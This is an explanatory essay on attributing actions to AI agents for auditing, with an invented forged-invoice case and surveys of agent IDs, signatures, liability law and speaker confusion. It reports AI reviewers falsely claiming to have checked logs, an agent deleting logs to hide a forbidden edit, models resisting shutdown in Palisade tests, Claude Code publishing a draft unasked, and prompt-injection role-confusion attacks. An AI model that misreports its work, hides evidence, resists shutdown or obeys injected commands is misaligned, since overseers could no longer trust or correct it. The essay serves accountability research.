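# Identifying AI Agents in Multi-Agent Systems for Accountability and Auditing

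## Agents, roles and what an audit has to establish

A multi-agent system is software in which several AI agents divide a task and pass work to one another. An agent is an AI model running with instructions, memory and tools that let it take actions such as searching a database or moving money. Companies use teams of agents hoping for better and faster results than one agent would produce. But teams make accountability harder, because when something goes wrong, several agents have handled the work, and someone has to establish which of them did what, in what role and with whose permission. Methods for establishing this include names and passwords, cryptographic keys, protected logs and statistical tests on text.

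*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) specifies each agent in a team by five settings: the model it runs on, its role, its tools, the other agents it can reach and the tasks it starts with. Only some of these help to tell agents apart. In the paper's software experiments, one project manager and eight programmers all ran on the same model, so knowing the model would not have ruled out any of them. The role, meaning the job and permissions a designer gives an agent, separates the manager from the programmers but not one programmer from another. Each agent works in its own conversation and cannot see the others' reasoning, so it learns about them through messages and shared files.

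### An invented case: the forged invoice

In a hypothetical case, a finance officer asks a system of five agents to pay the week's invoices. One invoice is a forgery that lists a thief's bank account under a real supplier's name.

1. The orchestrator, the agent that divides the task and assigns the parts, gives the other four their work.
2. Reader extracts the bank account number from the forged invoice.
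3. Matcher, whose job is to compare that number with the one in the company's supplier file, fails to do so.
4. Reviewer approves the payment.
5. Payer sends €4,800 to the thief's account.

A Reviewer could plausibly approve work without checking it properly. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had models review the work of a team in which one member had deleted log entries that revealed a forbidden edit. They counted a "false all-clear" when the reviewing model opened only some of the logs, failed to report the deletion and still made a claim about every log. Two Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, taken together, gave false all-clears in no runs with one or four teammates, 21% of runs with eight and 74% with sixteen. Two OpenAI models opened all sixteen logs every time. The controls link the effect to the amount of work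 under review, so a Reviewer with only four colleagues but a long queue of invoices may be closer to the sixteen-log condition.

### Four questions about one payment

To decide who is to blame for the €4,800, an auditor has to establish which agent acted, in which role, on whose authority, and whose act caused the loss. With a human clerk, the answers to all four questions often involve the same person. With five agents, they involve different ones, which is easiest to see by changing one fact of the case and keeping the rest the same.

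Attribution means establishing which agent produced a message or an action. Payer made the transfer in this case, but the bank's record of the login is not enough to establish that. If the thief had copied Payer's password and placed the order directly, the login record and the account permissions would look the same, even though Payer had not acted. Each action also needs its own attribution, because Payer sent the money but Reviewer sent the approval.

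Suppose instead that the orchestrator had given both matching and reviewing to a single agent. An auditor could correctly attribute the approval to that agent and still miss that nobody independent had looked at the account number. To notice this, the auditor would need to know which roles the agent had filled. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies recommend that developers separate duties into roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", and keep a registry that links each agent's identity to the roles it may fill.

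An agent's authority is separate from its identity and its role. The finance officer is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agents act, and the officer's permission reaches Payer through the orchestrator. This sequence of grants is called a delegation chain. If the officer had capped payments at €1,000, Payer would still be the agent that acted and paying would still be its role, but nobody would have authorised this transfer. In the original case, the chain may well be sound, because the officer asked for the week's invoices to be paid and the forgery looked like one of them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, also treats identification, authorisation, delegation and logging as separate areas of work. In it, NIST asks the public how to bind an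 agent's action back to a human's authorisation, but does not offer an answer.

The cyber agencies' guidance includes a hypothetical procurement case in which the logs name the correct agent but are still misleading. An attacker takes over a minor tool in a purchasing agent's workflow and, through it, uses the agent's wide permissions to change contracts and approve payments. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy", meaning a trusted agent that carries out an outsider's instructions. The logs look legitimate because they show a known agent using permissions it holds, and this delays detection.

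The auditor still has to establish what caused the loss. Asking whether the loss would have happened if an agent had acted differently identifies too many causes. The payment would have stopped if Matcher had compared the numbers and reported the mismatch, or if Reviewer had opened the supplier file. There would also have been no loss without Payer, but Payer did what its role required, as did Reader, which copied the number accurately. To find the faulty step, an auditor needs to know what each agent's role required and what would have happened if the agent had done it. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, similarly argues that causal responsibility is spread over roles and shared files, so an investigator has to trace alternatives through several components, not just one actor.

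Experimental evidence supports examining what agents fail to do as well as what they do. Srinivasan and colleagues had agents build software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. With the most capable model they tested, the team's safety score was 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. Three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on that task: whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Agents in teams tended to keep to their own assignments. A log of actions has no entry for a test that no agent ran, which is partly why finding causes needs its own methods.

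### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal of being able to determine whether a system followed its policy and, if it did not, who or what is responsible. Auditability is a property of the system, which must create and keep enough reliable evidence, and give auditors enough access to it, for them to determine this. Auditing is the process of reconstructing what happened from the evidence, comparing it with the policy and assigning responsibility.

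In the invoice case, auditing begins when the real supplier complains that the money never arrived, but auditability was settled much earlier, when someone decided what the five agents would record. The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which is hard to dispute on these definitions. If Matcher's lookups in the supplier file leave no record, no auditor can tell whether Matcher skipped the comparison or made it and ignored the result. The paper divides auditability into five dimensions, one of which is responsibility attribution.

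"Responsibility" in these definitions covers both the chain of authority behind the payment and the cause of the loss, which the invoice case separates. Nian and colleagues note that work on delegation addresses who has permission to act, while tracing who caused an outcome remains largely an open problem. They give an example in which one agent delegates a task to a second, which calls an outside service through a third party's add-on. The log records the second agent's call but not the first agent's request, so an auditor can't trace the delegation behind the call.

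None of the five agents can repay €4,800, so accountability has to end with a person or an organisation. This may be the operator, who runs the agents and can stop them, or a developer. Anita Srinivasan, in a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, considers agents from different companies that hand work to each other in combinations no human chose. She argues that without a record of each handoff, a claimant would find it nearly impossible to show which agent caused the harm, and a court would have no evidence on which to divide the fault. She wants each record to include the agent that acted, its instructions, its output and its developer. If Matcher and Reviewer came from two different vendors, those four fields would determine who could be sued with any prospect of success. They would not show whether the finance officer had authorised the payment, unless the instructions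 included that authorisation.

### One account, one transcript

Many companies could not fill in even the first field. Suppose the invoice company runs all five agents under a single service account (a login intended for software) named "finance-bot". The bank's log then shows only that finance-bot sent €4,800. Because the account needs every permission that any of the agents needs, any of the five could have sent the money, and the log doesn't show whether it was the agent whose role was to pay. An auditor can trace the authority for the payment only as far as the account. The supplier file's log may help explain the cause by showing that finance-bot never opened the file that day, but it cannot show which agent was supposed to open it.

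*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey in which 43% of organisations said that their agents use shared or generic service accounts, 31% said that agents operate under a human user's identity, and only 36% said that they give an agent a dedicated identity. The categories overlap because one organisation may do all three. In the same survey, 32% said they could "very clearly" distinguish an agent's actions from a human's. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release for the survey, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), omits the word "very", which makes the result sound worse than it is. Of the same respondents, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the context or initiator. The survey had 228 respondents, and its sponsor, Aembit, sells identity management for agents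 and helped write the questionnaire. The figures are therefore best read as evidence that shared accounts are common, not as a precise measure of how common. Telling agents from humans is also easier than telling agents from one another, so a company that can do the first may still be unable to tell Reviewer from Payer.

A merged transcript, which combines the messages of all five agents in one text, shows names beside the messages. Such a name is only a handle, a label that an agent uses in messages, and proves nothing by itself. If every agent can write to the transcript, any of them can write "Reviewer: approved". The transcript also shows what agents wrote, which may differ from what they did. For example, Matcher could report a comparison that it never made. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, recommends that auditors treat an agent's own narrative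 as a claim to test against records.

Better records have to come from the code around the model, which engineers call the harness. It runs the tools, assembles the text that the model receives and shortens the history when it grows too long. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), audit evidence is produced or lost in the harness, and current traces omit key fields and support attribution poorly. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation–Obligation Coupling*, that existing approaches may record messages, tool calls and dependencies without jointly representing what work remains, who is responsible for it and what evidence justifies treating it as done. In the invoice case, the records lack an entry showing that Matcher still owed a comparison when Reviewer approved.

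### Hashes, keys, signatures and roots of trust

Replacing handles with proof takes four tools from cryptography.

A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a program computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of the account number on the invoice gives a quite different one. With a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. If Reader's harness stores the invoice's hash when the invoice arrives, an auditor can recompute the hash a year later and compare the two.

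A key pair is two mathematically linked numbers. The holder keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Security depends on the private key being difficult to work out from the public one. The bank can test whether Payer holds its private key by sending a fresh random number and asking for a response that only that key could produce. The bank checks the response with the public key, and the private key never leaves Payer's machine.

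A digital signature applies the same idea to a message. Payer's software computes the hash of the payment order, combines it with the private key and attaches the result. The bank then checks the signature against the order and Payer's public key, and the check fails if even one digit of the order has changed. NIST's definition of *digital signature* covers the origin of the data, its integrity and "non-repudiation". In NIST's signature standard, non-repudiation means that the recipient can use the signature as evidence before a third party, and the signatory cannot easily deny it later. The term fits agents less well than people, because an operator usually controls the machines that store the private keys, and an operator that can read all five keys can sign as any of the five agents.

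A public key is a number that doesn't identify its owner. Someone has to vouch that the key belongs to Payer, usually by signing a certificate, a statement that pairs the key with the name. Checking that signature takes another public key, which someone must also vouch for. The chain ends at a root of trust, a party or key that everyone accepts without further proof. For the invoice company, this could be a registry run by its IT department. The cyber agencies recommend such a registry, with unique keys for every agent and no access for unlisted keys.

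| Tool | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches the one from which someone took the original hash. | It does not prove who made the file or whether the content is true; a forged invoice has a perfectly good hash. |
| Key pair | Whoever answered the challenge can use the private key. | It does not prove that only one agent can use the key, or that nobody stole it. |
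| Digital signature | Someone with the private key signed exactly this message. | It does not prove that the signer had authority, or that the message is correct. |
| Root of trust | A valid chain back to the root proves that its owner vouched, directly or through others, for the link between a key and a name. | It does not prove that the owner was honest or careful in vouching. |

With all of this in place, the forged invoice would still have gone through. Reviewer's key would have signed the approval, Payer's key would have signed the order, and both signatures would have passed every check. The auditor would have good evidence of which agents acted. If the registry also listed roles and the officer had signed the grant of authority, there would be good evidence of roles and authority too. The auditor would still have to find Matcher's omission.

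Recent research has challenged the mathematics behind digital signatures. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers, one of which describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to withstand quantum attacks. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports no immediate danger, since the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, agrees that there is no immediate danger but considers preparation for quantum computers urgent. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, relays a *New York Times* report that AI models have also identified a major vulnerability in elliptic-curve cryptography, which is already in use. Many signature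 schemes rest on elliptic curves, including Ed25519, which Nian and colleagues used to sign records in their experiments. If the weakness lets an attacker work out private keys, a signature made with such a scheme will no longer show who signed. Standard hash functions do not depend on elliptic curves, so a safely stored hash could still be used to detect changes to a file.

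## What counts as one agent

An auditor of the invoice case might conclude that Reviewer approved the payment, but "Reviewer" could mean an AI model, the model with its instructions and tools, one running copy, one conversation, a job in the team or, loosely, the company behind it. An operator can attach an identifier to any of these, and the choice limits what an auditor can later find out.

### Six things an identifier can name

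Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds. Suppose the model behind Reviewer tends to misread long account numbers. With an identifier for the weights, the auditor can find every other agent likely to make the same mistake. But the auditor cannot use that identifier to tell apart agents that share a model.

A configured system is a model together with its instructions, tools and surrounding software. Its identifier can help the auditor find out whether Matcher could open the supplier file and whether someone had changed Matcher's instructions the week before. However, a company can start a thousand copies of one configuration, and they would all share the same identifier.

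To find the copy that handled the forged invoice, the auditor needs an identifier for the instance. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for identifying individual instances because instances of the same system can behave differently. Their users give them different instructions, some malfunction, and an attacker may hijack one. If the forged invoice contained hidden instructions, only the instance that read it is affected, so the operator can leave the other 999 running.

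A session is one continuous conversation or login. Payer might have one session with the orchestrator and another with the bank. The bank's session number groups everything Payer did while logged in, but it doesn't connect the transfer to the approval that prompted it.

The last two identifiers refer to a role and an operator, not to software. A role identifier such as "Reviewer" shows which duties and permissions applied, but not what was filling the role at the time. An operator identifier shows who can stop the agents and whom a victim might sue, but all five agents share it.

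Hardware is a poor basis for an agent's identity. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that a conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world. A single chip can also process several instances at once.

### Copies, resets and successors

The six identifiers can change independently of one another. The table shows how five changes to Reviewer affect each one.

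| Change | Weights | Configured system | Instance | Session | Role | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company copies Reviewer mid-task | same | same | new for the copy | new for the copy | same | same |
| The harness clears Reviewer's context | same | same | depends on the definition | new | same | same |
| Reviewer hands its notes to a successor | same | same | new | new | same | same |
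| A different model takes over the role | new | new | new | new | same | same |
| Reviewer starts a short-lived subagent | often the same | often new | new | new | often new | usually the same |

A company might copy Reviewer, including its conversation so far, to get through a backlog. The two agents then act independently, so Chan and colleagues would give them separate identifiers and link the new one to its "ancestor". The link matters because any malicious email Reviewer read before it was copied is also in the copy's context. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest keeping the old identifier when a user reloads a saved conversation, since earlier incidents may still help explain the agent's behaviour.

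Whether an instance survives a reset depends on the definition of an instance. Chan and colleagues' basic definition ties an instance to a first user and a context window (the text the model can consider at once), so clearing the context creates a new instance even if the program never stops. An operator that numbers running programs would count one instance throughout. Counting by context window is safer for an audit, because after a reset Reviewer no longer has the conversation in which it approved the invoice. If someone asks why it approved the invoice, its answer may be a guess.

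Notes make succession harder to trace. Suppose Matcher runs out of context and leaves its successor a note that reads "supplier account checked", although it never checked the account. An auditor who looks only at the successor will find that it reasonably relied on the note. An ancestor link would lead back to the first Matcher, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a user can avoid the link by pasting old inputs into a new instance. The company running the model could look for similar inputs across a user's instances, but they consider this so intrusive that it may be appropriate only in high-stakes areas. An operator can more simply have its own harness record each handover.

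When a different model takes over a role, the name in the transcript stays the same. If the invoice company replaces Reviewer's model on Wednesday, an auditor who tests Reviewer on Friday is testing a different model from the one that approved the payment on Monday. Chan and colleagues would therefore change the system's identifier whenever the underlying model changes. The model can change even within a conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophy paper about what to count as an individual in a language model, discusses services that switch between a standard model and a reasoning model partway through. Records for such services need to give the model version for each action, because a single entry for the whole session could be wrong.

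A subagent may exist for only a few seconds, so its ID is useful afterwards only if someone has stored it with a link to the agent that started it. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that makes scam phone calls through many subagents, which run on several companies' systems. The telephone company records each subagent's ID, and investigators follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that investigators might reach the user through internet addresses, though more slowly, and that a scammer could run the agents privately, without IDs.

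An auditor can do all of this without deciding whether a copy is "really" Reviewer. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, compares AI systems to Pando, an aspen colony with many genetically identical trunks, and argues that there is no single obvious answer to what the individual is. For IDs, the choice of definition matters little as long as each ID points to its ancestors. Chan and colleagues note that different ways of drawing the boundary around an instance are then equivalent, because the same history is available either way.

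### What an agent ID should contain

Chan and colleagues (2024) propose an ID with two parts. The first is a unique identifier, with one string for the system and another for the instance, so the Reviewer in the invoice case might be "reviewer-v3:80412". The second is a set of attributes, meaning any information that could help someone decide whether to deal with the agent or investigate it later. They suggest starting with a system card (a document that describes the system and its test results), a database of the system's past incidents, and the IDs of the instance's ancestors and descendants. Some attributes would be restricted. For example, the user's identity might be available only to government authorities.

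*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also proposes letting an ID carry certificates and a link to a legally responsible person or company. A certificate might state which tools an agent can use, how much autonomy its operator has authorised or how it handles sensitive data. The paper warns that claims about an agent's future behaviour may become outdated as the agent runs, and that certifiers may not do their job. It cites evidence that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were less trustworthy than websites without one. Adding attributes to an ID therefore makes it more reliable only if someone checks them.

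Both papers are proposals. Since then, researchers have built prototypes, and these attach identity at different levels:

- *AICID* (2026) is a registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific work. Each contributor has a permanent number and a public profile. The minimum record gives the number, the agent's name and type, its base model and version, its human operator and its published works. There is no field for the instance, so two runs of the same agent would look identical. This may be enough for crediting a paper, but it would not single out the Reviewer that approved the invoice.
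- *Binding Agent ID* (2025) treats the agent's program file as its identity and uses biometrics to tie it to an operator. A cryptographic proof shows that the agent ran this program and not a substitute. If the file is the identity, a software update creates a new agent, while the program file alone cannot distinguish a thousand copies.
- *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) computes a neural network's weights from the agent's private key, so that a network with other weights fails the check. This ties identity closely to the model, but it rules out the common arrangement in which several agents share one.

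Deployed systems mostly take a less ambitious approach. According to the survey *AI Identity* (2026), standards bodies have mainly responded by treating agents as "workloads", or running pieces of software, rather than as users. One reason is that an agent's behaviour can't identify it, since the same prompt may lead to different actions each time. The SPIFFE standard gives each workload an address made up of a trusted domain and a path. The operator's choice of path determines what the address identifies. Every successor in the reviewer role will share an address that ends in "/reviewer", whereas an address that ends in a new number for each run identifies a single instance.

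For the invoice audit, a useful minimum would be the model version, configuration, instance, role, operator and links to ancestors. AICID's record covers the model version and the operator. The 2024 proposal covers most of the rest, but its suggested attributes omit the role, which an auditor needs in order to know what Reviewer should have done.

### A legal unit below the company

No AI system is a legal person, so the current method, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), is to trace each of its actions to a legal person, and through that person to humans. Courts therefore need identifiers that lead to the right company, but they do not need to decide whether Reviewer and its copy are one agent or two. Finding the right company is harder when several companies' agents share a task, and Anita Srinivasan argues that emerging liability rules assume a single agent.

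Arbel and colleagues call this link between an AI's action and a human "thin" identity. They consider it essential but expect it to become insufficient as agents work with less supervision. They compare an agent to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. A law that could punish only Wal-Mart would do little to deter such crimes, because the company often could not have known about them in advance, whereas the employee could have chosen not to commit them. Likewise, an agent's operator may have taken reasonable care, or may be bankrupt or abroad. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to influence agents directly, for example by taking away money or computing power that they need for their goals.

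A penalty deters misconduct only if it falls on whatever has the goals behind it. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a court that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, she has no reason to behave. If each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, punishing one leaves the other free to carry on, so the court has to punish both. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. For AI, they call the task of grouping models, instances and subagents by shared goals "thick" identity. A thousand instances of one model might cooperate or compete, and observers can't easily tell which, because two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

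There is little evidence about how models regard their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told models that a machine held their only copy and that they would never run again after a shutdown. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told this. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models' concern for themselves extends to their copies. But the message also made the shutdown sound permanent, and the models may have been responding to that.

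One proposed solution avoids counting agents by assigning liability to an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its owner would give a private key to a managing agent, which could give other agents limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. The law would treat any action taken with these credentials as the A-corp's own, and the A-corp could not defend itself by blaming a subagent. The unit of liability would thus be a pool of assets with a registered owner.

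Arbel and colleagues also predict that A-corps would come to behave like single agents. A managing agent would share control only with agents that had similar goals, because others might waste the assets. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money. If an outside contractor had run the five invoice agents as an A-corp, the invoice company could claim its €4,800 without showing whether Matcher or Reviewer was at fault. Knowing which was at fault would still help the A-corp's manager decide which of them to trust with the next invoice.

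Much of the criticism of legal personhood for AI concerns who would pay. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than they invested. Claudio Zucca, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), argues that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split a business among many of them with little money in each. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* warns that a firm could have an AI entity take risks the firm would not take itself, then let the entity fail. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage this, and want courts to readily hold owners personally liable when they abuse the legal form. Personal liability seems the stronger safeguard, since Zucca argues that minimum capital requirements lose their force when owners can split entities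 so cheaply.

Zucca's other objection is more relevant to what counts as one agent. Many AI entities would run on the same model, so one defect could cause harm through all of them at once. The model's developer is best placed to prevent this, but bears only a small part of the cost under current rules. Penalising each A-corp separately for such a defect would not address the source of the problem.

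Other critics reject penalising AI at all. *Law at the Speed of AI* considers personhood problematic because punishment works on people through their bodies and feelings, which AI systems lack. Arbel and colleagues answer that a penalty only has to make an agent's goal harder to reach. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that granting personhood to today's most advanced AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous", and that the systems' swarm-like nature makes them even less suitable for it.

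For a loss like the €4,800, the law does not need a stable unit smaller than the company, as long as the company is identifiable and solvent. Identifying smaller units is still useful as evidence, for instance to divide fault between two vendors. A separate legal unit would help where no human could reasonably have prevented the harm, but only if agents respond to the loss of assets as Arbel and colleagues predict. They offer an online simulation in which models adjust to legal incentives. The claim that large groups of agents would organise themselves into coherent A-corps goes much further and is still a prediction.

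### Two names, one model

Shared weights also matter for checks within a team. The invoice company gave matching and reviewing to different agents so that one could catch the other's mistakes. Suppose each agent misses one forgery in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one forgery in a hundred will get past both. If they always miss the same forgeries, one in ten will, the same as without Reviewer.

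*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. It compared 71 models' answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so upgrading two agents to more accurate models might reduce their mistakes but increase the share they have in common.

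These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not show how often Reviewer would miss what Matcher missed. They also compare different models, whereas Matcher and Reviewer may run on the same one. Two copies of one model would probably be more alike, and some indirect evidence supports this. Two related Llama models, one of which adds image processing to the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues also cite Fan Wu and others (2024), who found that a model's programs varied less than the programs in its training data, and that changing the prompt or the randomness settings did not solve this. Giving one model two job descriptions may therefore do little to make its errors independent.

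Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges by using one model's answers to grade the others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer correct when it makes the same mistake. A Reviewer that repeats Matcher's work and approves whenever the results agree has the same weakness.

Buying the two models from different vendors may help, but it doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public source connecting the two. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested one GPT model and three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and found six that all four got wrong. GPT and Claude gave some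 of their shared wrong answers with high confidence. The sample is very small, and at least one comparison was not statistically significant, but the results point the same way as the larger study.

None of these studies measured whether agents skip the same checks, which is closer to what went wrong with the forged invoice. Even so, an auditor shouldn't count two approvals as independent without knowing which models produced them, and a registry that lists only names and roles doesn't include that information. For a more independent check, the company could have an ordinary program compare the account number on the invoice with the one in the supplier file, digit by digit. The program would not be prone to a language model's errors, but it would still depend on Reader having copied the number correctly.

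## Keeping speakers and roles apart in a shared conversation

A registry can record which model, instance and role lie behind each name, but an agent doesn't consult the registry when it reads a message. Reviewer learns who said what from the text that its harness gives it. If that text doesn't clearly separate the speakers, Reviewer may rely on a check that nobody made, and it will repeat the mistake to anyone who later asks it what happened.

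### How several messages become one sequence

A language model reads a conversation as one long sequence. Before each of Reviewer's replies, the harness does four things:

1. It collects Reviewer's instructions and the conversation so far.
2. It puts a marker before each message to show what kind of source the message came from.
3. It converts everything, including the markers, into tokens, which are numbers that each stand for a word, part of a word or a marker.
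4. It ends the sequence with a marker that opens Reviewer's own turn, and the model continues from there.

OpenAI's guide to its "harmony" format lists five roles that identify the source of a message: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. "Assistant" marks the model's own output, and "tool" marks results from programs the model has called. "Chat roles" is a clearer term for these, because they have nothing to do with jobs such as Reviewer or Payer. In an example OpenAI publishes with its software for the format, the developer's message contains a list of tools and an instruction to answer in riddles. Only a few marker tokens separate the end of that message from a user's question about the weather.

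None of the five chat roles means "another agent", so a harness has to assign one of them to messages from other agents. The usual candidate is "user", which OpenAI (2024) defined in an early specification as input from end users or "a catch-all for data". Suppose the invoice company's harness uses "user". The table shows four lines of text that reach Reviewer, which doesn't see the last column.

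| Line | Chat role | Text | Actual source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | user | Orchestrator: Please review the €4,800 invoice. | Orchestrator |
| 2 | user | Reader: Account number extracted. Last month's note on this supplier: | Reader |
| 3 | user | Matcher: Account number matches the supplier file. | Reader, quoting the note |
| 4 | user | Matcher: Invoice received. | Matcher |

Three agents wrote these lines, but all four have the same label as a request from the finance officer would. The agents' names are ordinary text. Line 3 is part of Reader's message, but it starts with a name and a colon, just like line 4. Reviewer could easily conclude that Matcher has checked this invoice, when it only checked last month's. Reader accurately quoted an honest note here, but a thief could put the same words on a forged invoice.

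The harness could instead deliver each colleague's messages as tool output. In the harmony format, the tool's name replaces the chat role, so "Matcher" would appear in the marker and not just in the text. But when instructions conflict, OpenAI ranks the chat roles, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, assistant, tool. As tool output, the orchestrator's instructions would rank below everything else in the conversation, including Reviewer's own earlier remarks.

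### How models judge who is speaking

Even a correct marker may have less effect than its designers intended. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained classifiers called probes to estimate from a model's internal activity which chat role the model assigns to each token. They trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in each of the five markers, so that only the marker could explain a difference. They then labelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. In four open-weight models, the style of the text outweighed the marker, and the probes still gave these messages an average probability of 76–88% of being user text and at most 20% of being tool output.

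Simply stating who is speaking also had an effect. Ye and colleagues placed one unauthorised command on web pages in 212 different framings. Framings that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by the probes' user score. The score also predicted behaviour: over 1,000 trials, agents carried out the command 2% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 70% of the time in the highest. The command never changed, so its content cannot explain the difference. The experiments covered chat roles, not the names of fellow agents, but they suggest that "Matcher:" at the start of line 3 could affect who a model thinks is speaking more than the line's position inside Reader's message does.

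Separate channels have a similar weakness. The harmony format divides a model's output into three channels, which keep its private reasoning apart from its final answer. In a test conversation about gardening, the probes put the probability that gpt-oss-20b's reasoning was reasoning at 85%. The figure was still 85% when Ye and colleagues relabelled the whole conversation as user text. The harness can still use the channel labels to route each message, but channels don't guarantee that the next model will keep the contents apart.

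Models that process speech take a comparable shortcut. In *M3-SLU*, Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2025) built a test with over 12,000 items from recorded group conversations and found that models could often report what someone had said but not who had said it. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) traces such errors to models that infer the speaker from the meaning of the words instead of the voice. Inferring the speaker from content may work for a doctor and a patient, but it is a poor way to tell apart five agents that run on the same model and discuss the same invoice.

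Models can also mistake their own words for someone else's. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) describes this fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In a case from an earlier post, *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Claude found five typos in a draft article, told itself that they were intentional, added "Please deploy" and published the draft. When Dwyer asked about it, Claude answered, "Ha, no that was your message!" A user can't tell whether the harness attached the wrong marker or the model misread a correct one. A log of the exact sequence that the model received would show which happened.

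Controlled experiments suggest that such confusion depends on how a system stores the conversation. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether six models could distinguish words they had generated from words they had been given. The models recognised their own words almost perfectly when the test made few demands on memory. After a delay the pattern reversed, and they did somewhat better on the words they had been given than on their own.

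Some experimental systems let one agent read another's internal memory instead of exchanging text, so there is no message to label with a speaker's name. In *Mine or Yours* (2026), two agents each had their own priority, and the agent that received its partner's memory had to state which priority belonged to which agent. A Llama model assigned both correctly in 11.1% of episodes, compared with 12.6% when it had no access to the partner's memory and had to guess. The agent's own reports did not reveal the problem, because it signalled a foreign memory in 93.9% of answers even when the memory was a copy of its own. An auditor therefore can't expect an agent to notice that it has confused two speakers.

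### Agents that take over their partner's role

In longer conversations an agent may lose track of its own role. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had customer agents negotiate with seller agents over hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies, testing 22 model configurations as customers in more than 2,500 conversations. An agent was "echoing" when it began to speak or decide as its partner should, for example when a customer's agent started to offer the hotel's packages. GPT-4o judged the transcripts and agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150.

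Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the setting, and echoing began at about the eighth turn on average. Shekkizhar and colleagues counted only conversations that ended in a deal, so every case of echoing would have looked like a success in a log of outcomes. Explicit instructions to represent only the customer's interests reduced echoing a little, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in 64–73% of conversations.

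Newer models did better in some families. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales, while GPT-5 stayed between 2% and 10% in all three settings. But the older and much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, at 11.5%, echoed less than many newer models, and reasoning before each reply made little difference (32.8% with reasoning, 37.7% without). *ContextEcho* (2026), a later benchmark, measured a related problem, how far models gradually lose an assigned persona during long programming sessions. Of 23 frontier models from ten organisations, 17 drifted by more than its threshold, and neither model family nor the use of reasoning predicted the amount of drift. Newer models therefore seem less prone to swapping roles in short negotiations, but these results give no sign that the wider problem has gone away.

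One likely cause of confusion between speakers is a harness that gives every agent the same role labels. Suppose it keeps a single history of a negotiation in which the seller's lines are marked "assistant" and the buyer's are marked "user". These labels are correct for the seller's model, but when the buyer's model reads the same history, the seller's lines appear to be its own. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) avoids this by storing each message as a pair (s, c), where s is the true speaker and c is the text. Before agent i replies, the harness replaces s with SELF if s = i and with PARTNER otherwise, leaving the text and order of the messages unchanged.

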